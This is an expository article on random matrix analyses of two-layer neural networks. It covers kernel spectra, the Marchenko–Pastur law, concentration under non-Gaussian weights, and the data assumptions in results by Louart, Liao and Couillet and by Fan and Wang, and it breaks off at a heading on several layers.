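# Gaussian Assumptions and Universality in Random Matrix Analyses of Neural Networks

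## What does a random matrix analysis of a neural network calculate?

A random matrix analysis of a neural network gives formulas for the training error and test error of a large network whose hidden weights are random, and for the eigenvalues of its matrices. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. Random matrix theory is the branch of probability that studies large matrices with random entries, especially their eigenvalues. It grew out of the work of the statistician John Wishart in the 1920s and the physicist Eugene Wigner in the 1950s, and researchers have used it to analyse neural networks since about 2017. It applies to them because a network's weights are random numbers before training, and a wide network with many training samples produces large matrices.

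The proofs usually assume that the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the data are either Gaussian or bounded and nearly orthogonal, meaning that any two samples are nearly at right angles to each other. Photographs are not Gaussian, photographs of similar objects are far from orthogonal, and practitioners often start training from uniformly distributed weights. It therefore matters in practice how much of the theory depends on these assumptions.

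### The random feature model

A two-layer network takes an input vector x of d numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, applies an activation function σ to each of the N numbers that come out, and adds up the results with output weights a₁, …, a_N:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x),

where wᵣ is the r-th row of W. In the random feature model, W is random and stays fixed, and training changes only the output weights. The network is then linear in everything it learns. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht proposed the model in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel methods, which learn from a table of similarities between samples.

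Four matrices describe the model when there are n training samples.

| Matrix | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| X | d × n | the training samples, one per column, each of length about 1 |
| W | N × d | independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Y = σ(WX)/√N | N × n | the features, that is, the outputs of the N hidden units on the n samples |
| K = YᵀY | n × n | the inner products between the samples' feature vectors |

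K is the conjugate kernel. Each sample has length about 1 and each weight has variance 1, so every entry of WX has variance about 1 whatever the input dimension. The factor 1/√N makes each entry of K an average over the hidden units instead of a sum that grows with the width. Papers put these scaling factors in different places, which rescales the eigenvalues and the ridge penalty.

Training all the weights leads to a second kernel. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, start from the case where the weights move very little during training. The network is then close to its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights, which is again a linear model, and its features are the gradients of the output with respect to the weights. The neural tangent kernel is the n × n matrix of inner products between these gradients. For the two-layer network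 its (i, j) entry is

(1/N) Σᵣ [σ(wᵣ·xᵢ) σ(wᵣ·xⱼ) + aᵣ² σ′(wᵣ·xᵢ) σ′(wᵣ·xⱼ) xᵢ·xⱼ].

The first term comes from the output weights and is exactly the conjugate kernel. The second comes from the hidden weights.

### Ridge regression and the resolvent

Ridge regression chooses the output weights a that minimise ‖y − Yᵀa‖² + λ‖a‖², where y is the vector of training labels and the penalty λ > 0 discourages large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives (YYᵀ + λI)a = Yy. That is an N × N system, but the identity (YYᵀ + λI)Y = Y(YᵀY + λI) turns it into an n × n one:

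a = Y(K + λI)⁻¹y.

The prediction for a new sample x, also called its score, is the inner product of a with the feature vector σ(Wx)/√N. It equals k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, where the entries of k(x) are the inner products between the feature vector of x and that of each training sample.

So the trained network depends on the inverse of K + λI. For a number z that is not an eigenvalue of K, the matrix (K − zI)⁻¹ is the resolvent of K, and ridge regression uses it at z = −λ. Subtracting the network's predictions on the training samples from their labels leaves λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, and the mean squared training error follows:

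E_train = (λ²/n) yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y.

Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, looked at a case where the eigenvalues of K settle everything. Their network has to memorise noise: the labels are random, independent of the data, with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over such labels replaces the quadratic form by a trace, the sum of the diagonal entries:

E[E_train] = (λ²/n) E tr(K + λI)⁻² = −(λ²/n) ∂/∂λ E tr(K + λI)⁻¹.

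The last step holds because the derivative of (K + λI)⁻¹ with respect to λ is −(K + λI)⁻². The expected training loss is thus a derivative of the trace of the resolvent.

In terms of the eigenvalues s₁, …, sₙ of K, the expected error is the average of (λ/(sᵢ + λ))². An eigenvalue much larger than λ adds almost nothing to the error because the network fits the labels along its eigenvector, while a zero eigenvalue adds 1/n because the network cannot fit them there at all. With fewer hidden units than samples, K has at least n − N zero eigenvalues, and for a nonlinear activation the error tends to 1 − N/n as λ → 0.

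Real labels are related to the data, so the training error depends on how y lines up with the eigenvectors of K as well as on the eigenvalues. The test error also depends on k(x). Most proofs analyze the resolvent of K because it contains both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors. *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks* (Louart, Liao and Couillet, 2017) proved a limit for the training error with general labels. Its method did not yield a proof for the test error, so it proposed a formula on heuristic grounds.

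### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The eigenvalue distribution of K puts weight 1/n on each of its n eigenvalues, like a histogram with very fine bins. Its Stieltjes transform is the normalised trace of the resolvent:

m(z) = (1/n) tr(K − zI)⁻¹ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1/(sᵢ − z).

In this notation, the expected error on random labels is the expected value of λ²m′(−λ). The transform determines the eigenvalue distribution completely, because the imaginary part of m just above a point x on the real axis, divided by π, gives the density of eigenvalues near x. Some authors, including Pennington and Worah, define m with the opposite sign.

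K is random, and two draws of W give different matrices however large the network is. But in a large network, m(z) and the training error, both single numbers computed from K, barely change from one draw to the next. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2026) bases its overview of the field on this contrast between large random matrices, which do not settle near their averages, and many scalars computed from them, which do. A random matrix analysis calculates the values at which those scalars settle.

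The classic example needs no network. Suppose that the entries of Y are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/N. The average of K is then the identity matrix, so the population eigenvalues, those of the averaged matrix, all equal 1. The eigenvalues of K itself do not. Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed in 1967 that when n and N grow with n/N approaching a constant c, they fill the interval from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)². Writing s₋ and s₊ for these two edges, the density at x is

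√((s₊ − x)(x − s₋)) / (2πcx),

and if c > 1 a further fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. With 1,000 samples and 4,000 hidden units, c is 1/4 and the eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25.

This spread changes the error. With λ = 0.25 and random labels, the expected training error would be (0.25/1.25)² = 0.04 if every eigenvalue were 1. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, m solves czm² − (1 − c − z)m + 1 = 0. Solving this equation at z = −0.25 with c = 1/4, and then differentiating, gives an error of about 0.065, which is some 60 per cent higher.

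The effect is largest at n = N, where the lower edge of the interval reaches zero. Tiny eigenvalues of K become very large eigenvalues of the resolvent, and the test error rises sharply when there is almost no ridge penalty. The error falls again as the width moves away from n in either direction, which gives the "double descent" curve. Liao and Mahoney derive the same peak for nonlinear two-layer networks.

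The law describes the bulk, the continuous mass of eigenvalues. A few outliers can lie outside the bulk without changing the limit, because each has a weight of only 1/n.

### The proportional regime and infinite width

The calculation above uses the proportional regime, in which n, d and N grow together at fixed ratios. An older way to study wide networks keeps n fixed and lets N go to infinity. Each entry of K is an average of N independent terms, so by the law of large numbers K converges to its average over the random weights, the expected kernel Φ. In the independent-entries example, Φ is the identity, so all n eigenvalues of K go to 1.

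In the proportional regime each entry of K still converges, but the number of entries also grows. With 1,000 samples and 4,000 units, a typical off-diagonal entry differs from its average by about 1/√4000, or 0.016. There are about a million such entries, and together their small errors push some eigenvalues from 1 up to 2.25. *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices* (Wang and Zhu, 2021) proves for Gaussian weights that the largest eigenvalue of K − Φ, in absolute value, is of order √(n/N) when there are more units than samples. It also shows that, as n/N shrinks, the training error of the random feature model approaches that of ridge regression with Φ in place of K. The Marchenko–Pastur edges approach 1 at the same √(n/N) rate, and at n/N = 1/10,000 the eigenvalues lie between 0.98 and 1.02.

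Fan and Wang (2020) point out in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* that the infinite-width and proportional-width regimes differ even for a linear network, σ(x) = x. The infinite-width kernel is XᵀX, the inner products of the raw data, while at proportional width the eigenvalues also include Marchenko–Pastur noise. Pennington and Worah chose the proportional regime because, in their view, most successful deep networks have roughly similar numbers of samples and parameters.

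### Hermite coefficients and universality

A real feature matrix does not have independent entries, since all the entries in a row of Y come from the same weight vector. The activation function matters too, though in most of the limits it enters only through a few numbers. Let ξ be a standard Gaussian variable. The Hermite polynomials h₀ = 1, h₁(ξ) = ξ, h₂(ξ) = (ξ² − 1)/√2 and so on each have mean square 1, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. Any activation for which σ(ξ) has a finite mean square splits into them:

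σ(ξ) = Σᵣ ζᵣ hᵣ(ξ), with ζᵣ = E[σ(ξ)hᵣ(ξ)].

These ζᵣ are the Hermite coefficients of σ. The first three measure its constant, linear and quadratic parts, and the squares of all the coefficients add up to the mean square of σ(ξ).

For tanh, ζ₀ and ζ₂ are zero by symmetry and ζ₁ is about 0.606. The mean square of tanh(ξ) is 0.394, of which the linear part accounts for 0.606² ≈ 0.367, so tanh is mostly linear under a Gaussian input. The slope of the linear part is 0.606 rather than 1, the slope of tanh at the origin, because inputs of variance 1 often reach the flat parts of the curve. The centred absolute value |ξ| − √(2/π) has ζ₁ = 0 and therefore no linear part. Pennington and Worah found that when the weights and data are Gaussian and ζ₁ = 0, the eigenvalues of K follow the Marchenko–Pastur law in the limit, as though the entries of Y were independent.

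The Gaussian variable ξ replaces wᵣ·x, the input to a hidden unit. This is exact if the weights are Gaussian and x has length 1. For other weights, the substitution relies on the central limit theorem, the most familiar case of universality. The sum of many independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, divided by the square root of their number, is close to Gaussian. Dice scores shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 give the same limit, because it depends only on the mean and variance. The Marchenko–Pastur law is universal in the same way. At n/N = 1/4, a matrix of random signs ±1/√N has eigenvalues between 0.25 and 2.25, as a Gaussian matrix does.

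A limit is universal when it depends on a distribution only through a few numbers, usually its mean and covariance. In a network, this may be the distribution of the weights, the data or the features, and universality for one does not guarantee universality for the others.

Authors trade the assumptions against one another. Pennington and Worah took both weights and data to be Gaussian. Benigni and Péché (2019), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, allowed other distributions without heavy tails, but required a real analytic activation function, one that equals its Taylor series around every point. Fan and Wang's theorem is a typical example of the kind that treats the data as fixed. For a network with one hidden layer, they assume the following:

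- The weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The samples have length close to 1 and are nearly orthogonal to one another, and the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX stays bounded as the matrices grow.
- The activation function has bounded first and second derivatives, and under a standard Gaussian input its mean is 0 and its mean square is 1.
- The number of samples, the input dimension and the width all go to infinity, with n/N approaching a fixed positive number.

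## What do Gaussian weights make possible?

Gaussian weights, which come first in Fan and Wang's list, serve two purposes in proofs of this kind. They give an exact formula for the expected kernel Φ, and they keep certain random quantities close to their averages. Many other distributions can also serve the second purpose. We can tell the two apart by holding the data matrix X fixed, so that the weights are the only source of randomness.

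### An exact formula for the expected kernel

Let w be the weight vector of one hidden unit, or neuron. Averaging K over the weights gives

Φᵢⱼ = E[σ(w·xᵢ) σ(w·xⱼ)].

Φᵢⱼ is an average over d random weights, where d may be in the thousands, but Gaussian weights reduce it to an integral over two variables. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the neuron's inputs w·x₁, …, w·xₙ are jointly Gaussian. Their means are 0, and the covariance of the i-th and j-th is xᵢ·xⱼ, so their covariance matrix is XᵀX. A jointly Gaussian distribution with mean 0 is determined by its covariance matrix, so Φᵢⱼ depends on the data only through the lengths of xᵢ and xⱼ and their inner product. Rotating the whole dataset preserves these quantities and therefore leaves Φ unchanged.

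For some activations the integral has a closed form. Take the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(t) = max(t, 0). A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so only the part of w in the plane of xᵢ and xⱼ matters. If θ is the angle between the two samples, both inputs are positive when w points into a wedge of angle π − θ, and outside the wedge the product is zero. Louart and colleagues integrate over the wedge in polar coordinates and obtain

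Φᵢⱼ = (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ / 2π) [ρ arccos(−ρ) + √(1 − ρ²)], where ρ = cos θ.

They list similar formulas for other activations. For samples of length 1, ρ is just xᵢ·xⱼ, and some of the entries are as follows.

| Activation σ(t) | Φᵢⱼ | Orthogonal samples | Identical samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | ρ | 0 | 1 |
| max(t, 0) | [ρ arccos(−ρ) + √(1 − ρ²)] / 2π | 0.159 | 0.5 |
| \|t\| | (2/π) [ρ arcsin ρ + √(1 − ρ²)] | 0.637 | 1 |
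| erf(t) | (2/π) arcsin(2ρ/3) | 0 | 0.465 |
| cos(t) | e⁻¹ cosh ρ | 0.368 | 0.568 |
| sin(t) | e⁻¹ sinh ρ | 0 | 0.432 |

The cosine and sine kernels add up to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2), so a very wide network with half cosine neurons and half sine neurons behaves like a kernel method with a Gaussian kernel.

The column for orthogonal samples shows the effect of an activation with a nonzero average. With 1,000 orthogonal samples, the ReLU kernel has 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.159 everywhere else. One of its eigenvalues is about 159.5, and the other 999 are 0.341. The large eigenvalue comes from the constant part of the activation.

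### Why the random quantities barely fluctuate

A function f is L-Lipschitz if moving its argument by a distance r changes its value by at most Lr. Let g be a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables. Every L-Lipschitz function of g then satisfies

P(|f(g) − E f(g)| ≥ t) ≤ C exp(−ct²/L²),

with constants C and c that do not depend on the dimension of g. This is the concentration property. The length of g, for instance, is a 1-Lipschitz function. In 10,000 dimensions it is about 100, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

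The proofs need a version of this for quadratic forms. Let u = σ(Xᵀw) be the vector of one neuron's outputs on the n samples, and let A be a fixed n × n matrix that stretches no vector by more than a factor of 1. The average of uᵀAu is exactly tr(ΦA), because the average of uuᵀ is Φ. Louart and colleagues proved that in the proportional regime, when the activation is Lipschitz and the largest singular value ‖X‖ of the data matrix stays bounded,

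P(|uᵀAu/N − tr(ΦA)/N| > t) ≤ C exp(−cN min(t, t²)).

The typical deviation is therefore of order 1/√N. In classical random matrix theory, such bounds follow from the independence of a vector's entries. The entries of u are not independent, so the bound here follows from concentration instead.

The map from w to u is Lipschitz, because multiplying by Xᵀ stretches distances by at most ‖X‖ and applying σ to each entry stretches them by at most the Lipschitz constant of σ. Lipschitz functions of u therefore concentrate too. The quadratic form is not Lipschitz everywhere, because it gets steeper as u gets longer. But the length of u is a Lipschitz function of u, so it stays below a constant times √N except with exponentially small probability. Inside a ball of that radius the quadratic form is Lipschitz, with a constant small enough for the bound. The proof changes the form outside the ball and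 shows that the change has little effect.

If A is the identity and the samples are 1,000 orthogonal unit vectors, a ReLU neuron's mean squared output over the samples is 0.5, give or take about 0.035. If the samples are instead 1,000 copies of a single unit vector x, the mean squared output is σ(w·x)², so averaging over the samples does not reduce its randomness. The bound is uninformative in this case because ‖X‖ is √1000 and grows with the number of copies.

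### Which other weights concentrate

Louart and colleagues assume that each weight is ψ(ξ), where ξ is standard Gaussian and ψ is Lipschitz, so the weights themselves need not be Gaussian. A Lipschitz function of a Lipschitz function is Lipschitz, so the weights keep the concentration property. Uniformly distributed weights qualify, since the function that turns a Gaussian variable into a uniform one has a bounded slope. Concentration also doesn't require the weights within a neuron to be independent. *Fitting an ellipsoid to a quadratic number of random points* (2023) notes that every Lipschitz function of a vector drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d concentrates. Louart and colleagues expect their method to extend to any weight vector with exponential concentration, including some with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

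Weights of +1 or −1 with equal probability are not Lipschitz functions of Gaussian variables, because a Lipschitz function is continuous and cannot jump between two values. They also violate the concentration bound that holds for Gaussian vectors. Let f(v) be the distance from v to the nearest vector of signs whose entries add up to zero or less. This function is 1-Lipschitz. If the entries of a sign vector add up to s > 0, reaching the nearest such vector takes s/2 sign flips, so the distance is √(2s). For a random sign vector in 10,000 dimensions, f is zero about half the time and typically about 12 the other half. Its fluctuations grow like the fourth root of the dimension, whereas a 1-Lipschitz function of a standard Gaussian vector has fluctuations of at most order 1 in any dimension.

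Random signs satisfy a weaker form of concentration, which Michel Talagrand proved for convex Lipschitz functions of any independent bounded entries. *A note on the Hanson-Wright inequality for random vectors with dependencies* (Adamczak, 2014) showed that this convex concentration is enough to control quadratic forms in the random vector. The result covers a linear network, where u = Xᵀw and uᵀAu is a quadratic form in w, but not a nonlinear one, because a convex function of σ(Xᵀw) is generally not convex in w.

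This affects how far one can trust later statements of the result. Liao and Mahoney restate it for independent sub-gaussian weights, whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Random signs are sub-gaussian, so the restatement covers more than the original proof. Convex concentration cannot justify the wider statement, since Adamczak points out that a vector of independent sub-gaussian entries may lack even that property with a constant that holds in every dimension.

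### Leaving out one neuron

Concentration turns the expected kernel into a formula for the resolvent. Let uᵣ be the output vector of neuron r, so that K = (1/N) Σᵣ uᵣuᵣᵀ, and let Q = (K − zI)⁻¹ with z negative, as in ridge regression, where z = −λ. Since (K − zI)Q = I,

(1/N) Σᵣ uᵣuᵣᵀQ = I + zQ.

If uᵣ and Q were independent, averaging the left side would give ΦE[Q]. They are not, because neuron r contributes to Q. So take it out, and write Q₋ᵣ for the resolvent of the network without neuron r. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a single term like uᵣuᵣᵀ, yields

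uᵣᵀQ = uᵣᵀQ₋ᵣ / (1 + uᵣᵀQ₋ᵣuᵣ/N).

Q₋ᵣ depends only on the other N − 1 neurons. From the point of view of neuron r it is a fixed matrix, so the quadratic form in the denominator is close to tr(ΦQ₋ᵣ)/N. That trace barely changes from one draw of the weights to the next, and putting neuron r back changes its average only by an amount of order 1/N. All N denominators are therefore close to the same number, 1 + δ, where δ is the typical value of tr(ΦQ)/N. The first equation becomes

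(1/(1 + δ)) · (1/N) Σᵣ uᵣuᵣᵀQ₋ᵣ ≈ I + zQ.

Now uᵣ and Q₋ᵣ are independent, and the average of uᵣuᵣᵀQ₋ᵣ is ΦE[Q₋ᵣ], which is close to ΦE[Q]. Averaging both sides gives ΦE[Q]/(1 + δ) ≈ I + zE[Q]. Solving for E[Q] gives the approximation Q̄, and putting Q̄ into the definition of δ gives a second equation:

Q̄ = (Φ/(1 + δ) − zI)⁻¹,

δ = tr(ΦQ̄)/N.

Each equation contains the other's unknown, but for negative z they have exactly one solution with δ > 0. The equations depend only on the kernel Φ, the width N and the number z, not on the random network.

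The number δ measures the effect of finite width. At z = −λ, no eigenvalue of Q̄ exceeds 1/λ, so δ is at most tr(Φ)/(λN). Therefore δ goes to 0 in the infinite-width limit, and Q̄ becomes (Φ − zI)⁻¹, the resolvent of the expected kernel.

### The theorem of Louart, Liao and Couillet

The derivation dropped an error at each approximation, and a proof has to show that N such errors do not add up to something large. Louart and colleagues published the proof in *The Annals of Applied Probability* in 2018. Their assumptions are these:

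- Each weight is a Lipschitz function of its own independent standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The activation function is Lipschitz, which includes ReLU, the sigmoid and the absolute value.
- The number of samples, the input dimension and the width grow together, with ratios that stay away from zero and infinity.
- The data matrix is fixed, and its largest singular value stays bounded.

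Under these conditions, for a fixed penalty λ > 0 and any ε > 0, the operator norm of E[Q] − Q̄ is at most a constant times N^(−1/2+ε). With probability one, the eigenvalue distribution of K approaches the distribution whose Stieltjes transform is m(z) = (1/n) tr Q̄.

The theorem does not require the activation to have mean zero or the samples to be nearly orthogonal. ReLU therefore needs no centring, and a dataset of orthogonal vectors in which every sample appears twice satisfies the assumptions, because the duplication raises ‖X‖ only from 1 to √2.

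The limiting distribution of K's eigenvalues was already known from sample covariance matrices. It is the same as the limit for Φ^(1/2)ZᵀZΦ^(1/2)/N, a sample covariance matrix with population covariance Φ, where Z is an N × n matrix of independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Replacing each neuron's output vector, which is a nonlinear function of the weights, with a Gaussian vector that has the same second moments therefore leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged in the limit.

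Taking the trace of (Φ/(1 + δ) − zI)Q̄ = I shows that 1/(1 + δ) = 1 − c − czm(z), with c = n/N. This removes δ and leaves a single equation in terms of the eigenvalues φ₁, …, φₙ of Φ:

m(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1 / [(1 − c − czm(z))φᵢ − z].

When every φᵢ is 1, the equation reduces to the quadratic equation for the Marchenko–Pastur law. In general, its solution describes the Marchenko–Pastur law spread out by the eigenvalues of Φ, an operation called free multiplicative convolution. *Deterministic equivalent of the conjugate kernel matrix associated to artificial neural networks* (Chouard, 2023) extended the approximation of the resolvent to networks with several layers and biases, using the fact that a Lipschitz function of a concentrated vector is also concentrated.

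The same tools give the training error. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the eigenvectors of Φ, let y be the vector of labels, which must stay bounded, and write pᵢ = φᵢ/(1 + δ) at z = −λ. The training error approaches

(1/n) Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)² (λ/(pᵢ + λ))² (1 + κpᵢ),

where κ = S₁/(1 − S₂), S₁ = (1/N) Σⱼ pⱼ/(pⱼ + λ)² and S₂ = (1/N) Σⱼ pⱼ²/(pⱼ + λ)².

Without the last factor, this would be the training error of ridge regression with the fixed kernel Φ/(1 + δ). The last factor is the extra error from the randomness of a finite number of neurons. In the earlier example with Φ = I, n/N = 1/4, λ = 0.25 and random labels, the two factors are 0.0557 and 1.171, and their product, 0.065, matches the result from the Marchenko–Pastur law. Louart and colleagues diagonalise Φ once to compute the errors for every λ, and report that this took between a hundredth and a five-hundredth of the time needed to simulate the network.

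The test error was hard to analyze with this method because it involves products of the training features and the test features, so the analysis needs a bound on the largest singular value of the feature matrix. Concentration only controls the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries, which gives a bound that can be too large by a factor of up to √n. Louart and colleagues hoped that Gaussian integration by parts, the identity E[ξf(ξ)] = E[f′(ξ)], would give finer control. But the identity needs a factor that is linear in the weights, and no such factor remains after the activation function is applied.

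### A worked example

Suppose that the samples are orthogonal and of length 1, and that σ has mean 0 and mean square 1 under a standard Gaussian input. Then Φ = I. Take 1,000 samples, 4,000 neurons and z = −1. Q̄ is a multiple of the identity, with diagonal entries

1/(1/(1 + δ) + 1) = (1 + δ)/(2 + δ),

and the equation for δ is

δ = (1/4)(1 + δ)/(2 + δ), or 4δ² + 7δ − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is δ = (√65 − 7)/8 ≈ 0.133. Iterating the right-hand side from δ = 0 also converges to it, giving 0.125, 0.1324 and 0.1328. The normalised trace of the resolvent is then 1.133/2.133 ≈ 0.531, compared with 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 at infinite width.

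The gap comes from the spread of the eigenvalues. They still average 1, but the function 1/(s + 1) is convex, so eigenvalues below 1 raise its average by more than those above 1 lower it.

Changing the activation to ReLU changes only Φ, which then has 999 eigenvalues of 0.341 and one of 159.5. These give δ ≈ 0.065 and a trace of about 0.757, compared with 0.745 at infinite width. The large eigenvalue barely affects δ or the trace because it is only one of a thousand.

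### Which step needs Gaussian weights

The derivation uses two facts about the weights, neither of which requires a Gaussian distribution. Different neurons have independent weight vectors, so the average of uᵣuᵣᵀQ₋ᵣ splits into ΦE[Q₋ᵣ]. Quadratic forms in a neuron's outputs concentrate, so all the denominators are close to 1 + δ. The two equations for Q̄ and δ therefore also hold as written for uniform weights.

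Only the calculation of Φ needs Gaussian weights. The matrix in the theorem is an average over the distribution of the network's weights, and the arccosine formula gives that average only when the inputs to the neuron are jointly Gaussian. For uniform weights, one would have to derive the average separately or estimate it from many random draws, and it can depend on the fourth moment of the weights as well as their variance. Benigni and Péché regard this dependence as the major difference between K and an ordinary sample covariance matrix, whose limiting eigenvalues do not depend on such details.

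## Why are the data assumed to be bounded and nearly orthogonal?

With Gaussian weights, the limiting eigenvalues of K depend on the data only through the expected kernel Φ. Each entry of Φ is a nonlinear function of the inner product of two samples, so in general one has to compute the whole matrix and diagonalise it. But when the inner products are small, the function is nearly linear, and the eigenvalues of Φ follow directly from those of XᵀX. The proofs therefore assume nearly orthogonal data. They also assume bounded data to keep the operator norms of the matrices bounded, which the concentration arguments require.

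### The four conditions

Fan and Wang call a data matrix (ε, B)-orthonormal if it satisfies four inequalities:

- |‖xᵢ‖² − 1| ≤ ε for every sample,
- |xᵢ·xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair of different samples,
- ‖X‖ ≤ B, where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value,
- Σᵢ (‖xᵢ‖² − 1)² ≤ B².

As the number of samples grows, B stays fixed and ε shrinks.

The input w·xᵢ to a neuron has variance ‖xᵢ‖². The first condition makes this variance close to 1 for every sample, so one set of Hermite coefficients describes the activation on the whole dataset. The second condition requires the samples to be nearly orthogonal.

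Louart and colleagues also needed the third condition, a bound that does not follow from the first two. Suppose 10,000 samples of length 1 have pairwise inner products all equal to 0.01. Each pair is almost orthogonal, yet XᵀX has an eigenvalue of about 101, because the small inner products all have the same sign and add up.

The fourth condition bounds a rank-one term that the mean of the activation adds to Φ. Fan and Wang choose σ so that σ(ξ) has mean 0 under a standard Gaussian input, but a sample with ‖xᵢ‖² = 1 + δ produces an input of variance 1 + δ, and the average output is about δζ₂/√2. The only nonzero eigenvalue of the rank-one term is the sum of the squares of these averages. For 10,000 samples with δ = 0.05 and a centred ReLU scaled to mean square 1, that eigenvalue is nearly 3, and without the fourth condition it would keep growing with the number of samples. Independent Gaussian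 samples satisfy the condition, since δ is of order √(2/d) and the sum of δ² over the samples is about 2n/d. Rescaling every sample to length 1 satisfies both the first and fourth conditions.

Fan and Wang also require ε·n^(1/4) to tend to 0. The exponent 1/4 comes from the expansion of Φ.

### Expanding the expected kernel

Let u and v be standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. The average of h_r(u)h_s(v) is ρʳ if r = s and 0 otherwise. For samples of length 1, the inputs w·xᵢ and w·xⱼ are such a pair with ρ = xᵢ·xⱼ, so

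Φᵢⱼ = ζ₀² + ζ₁²ρ + ζ₂²ρ² + ζ₃²ρ³ + …

Suppose that σ has mean 0 and mean square 1. Then ζ₀ = 0 and the other squares add up to 1. Write b for ζ₁, which integration by parts shows to be the average slope E[σ′(ξ)]. On the diagonal ρ = 1, and the series adds up to 1. Off the diagonal, the first term is b²ρ and the rest is at most (1 − b²)ρ² in absolute value. Therefore

Φ = b²XᵀX + (1 − b²)I + R,

where R has zeros on the diagonal and entries of size at most (1 − b²)ε² elsewhere.

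The squared Frobenius norm of R, the sum of its squared entries, is at most n²ε⁴. Fan and Wang show that if two symmetric matrices differ by R, their Stieltjes transforms at z differ by at most ‖R‖_F / (√n (Im z)²). So R does not affect the limiting eigenvalue distribution if n²ε⁴/n = nε⁴ tends to 0, or equivalently if ε·n^(1/4) → 0. When the lengths are close to 1 but not exactly 1, the diagonal adds errors of order ε, which contribute nε² to the squared norm and ε² after division by n.

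By the same count, the linear term has to stay. Its off-diagonal entries are of order ε, so it contributes nε². Independent samples in the proportional regime have inner products of order 1/√n, so nε² stays of order 1 while nε⁴ vanishes.

Fan and Wang obtained the ε² bound from a Taylor expansion of σ, assuming a bounded second derivative, which rules out ReLU. Chouard used Hermite polynomials instead and covered activations that are not differentiable everywhere.

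For a standard Gaussian input, a straight line captures a share b² ≈ 0.733 of the variance of the centred and rescaled ReLU, σ(t) = (max(t, 0) − 0.399)/0.584. The quadratic term adds ζ₂² ≈ 0.233, and the remaining 0.033 comes from the fourth and higher even orders.

| Inner product ρ | Linear formula b²ρ | With the quadratic term | Exact Φᵢⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00733 | 0.00736 | 0.00736 |
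| 0.1 | 0.0733 | 0.0757 | 0.0757 |
| 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.425 | 0.426 |

The linear formula is too low by 0.3 per cent at ρ = 0.01, by 3 per cent at 0.1 and by 14 per cent at 0.5.

For 3,000 Gaussian samples in 1,000 dimensions, a typical inner product is about 0.03 and ‖R‖_F²/n is about 0.0005. The latter is an upper bound on the average squared distance between the sorted eigenvalues of Φ and those of the linear formula, so a typical eigenvalue moves by at most about 0.02. The worst-case bound is much weaker at this size because it uses the largest inner product for every pair. Among the 4.5 million pairs, the largest is around 0.16, which gives nε⁴ ≈ 2. The bound becomes small only for much larger matrices.

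R can still matter for individual eigenvalues. With this ReLU, its entries are almost all positive and average about 0.233/1,000. A 3,000 × 3,000 matrix filled with that number has one nonzero eigenvalue, about 0.7, which does not shrink as the matrices grow in the proportional regime. One eigenvalue in 3,000 does not affect the bulk, but the linear formula can miss an outlier. Controlling every eigenvalue requires a bound on the operator norm of the error, and Chouard also gives estimates in this stronger norm.

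### A linear part plus noise

The matrix b²XᵀX + (1 − b²)I is also the expected kernel of a much simpler set of features:

Y_lin = (bWX + √(1 − b²) Z)/√N,

where Z is an N × n matrix of standard Gaussian noise, independent of W and X. The first term is a linear network. The second is noise that differs from sample to sample and from neuron to neuron. Since the bulk of K depends on the features only through Φ, the nonlinear features and Y_lin have the same limiting eigenvalue distribution.

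σ(WX) behaves as if it had added noise, even though it contains no randomness beyond W and X. Consider the quadratic part of one neuron's output, ζ₂h₂(w·xᵢ). For two samples with inner product ρ, the quadratic parts have correlation ρ². At ρ = 0.03 that is 0.0009, so they're almost uncorrelated, even though the same weights produced both. The higher-order parts are even less correlated. Each sample's nonlinear part is perfectly correlated with itself, which gives the diagonal term. The nonlinear parts therefore contribute a multiple of the identity to the covariance between samples, as independent noise would.

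*A note on the Pennington-Worah distribution* (Péché, 2019) expresses the limiting eigenvalue distribution for random W and X in terms of the Marchenko–Pastur law and information-plus-noise matrices, each the sum of a signal matrix and an independent noise matrix. *A Random Matrix Perspective on Mixtures of Nonlinearities in High Dimensions* (Adlam, Levinson and Pennington, 2021) bases its proof on a Gaussian matrix with the same correlations as the nonlinear features. *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* (2024) also concludes that the nonlinear matrix is spectrally equivalent to its linear version plus an independent matrix with independent entries.

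These are statements about eigenvalues. The claim that the replacement also preserves the training and test errors needs a separate proof.

For ReLU, the linear part carries 73 per cent of the mean square and the noise 27 per cent. The noise helps the network memorise random labels when there are fewer input dimensions d than samples n. In that case a linear network has at least n − d zero eigenvalues and cannot fit the labels in those directions, however wide it is. With any nonlinear activation, the noise replaces the zero eigenvalues of Φ with 1 − b². Consistent with this, Pennington and Worah found that at a fixed ridge penalty the training error on random labels is lower when b² is a smaller share of the mean square.

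### Several layers

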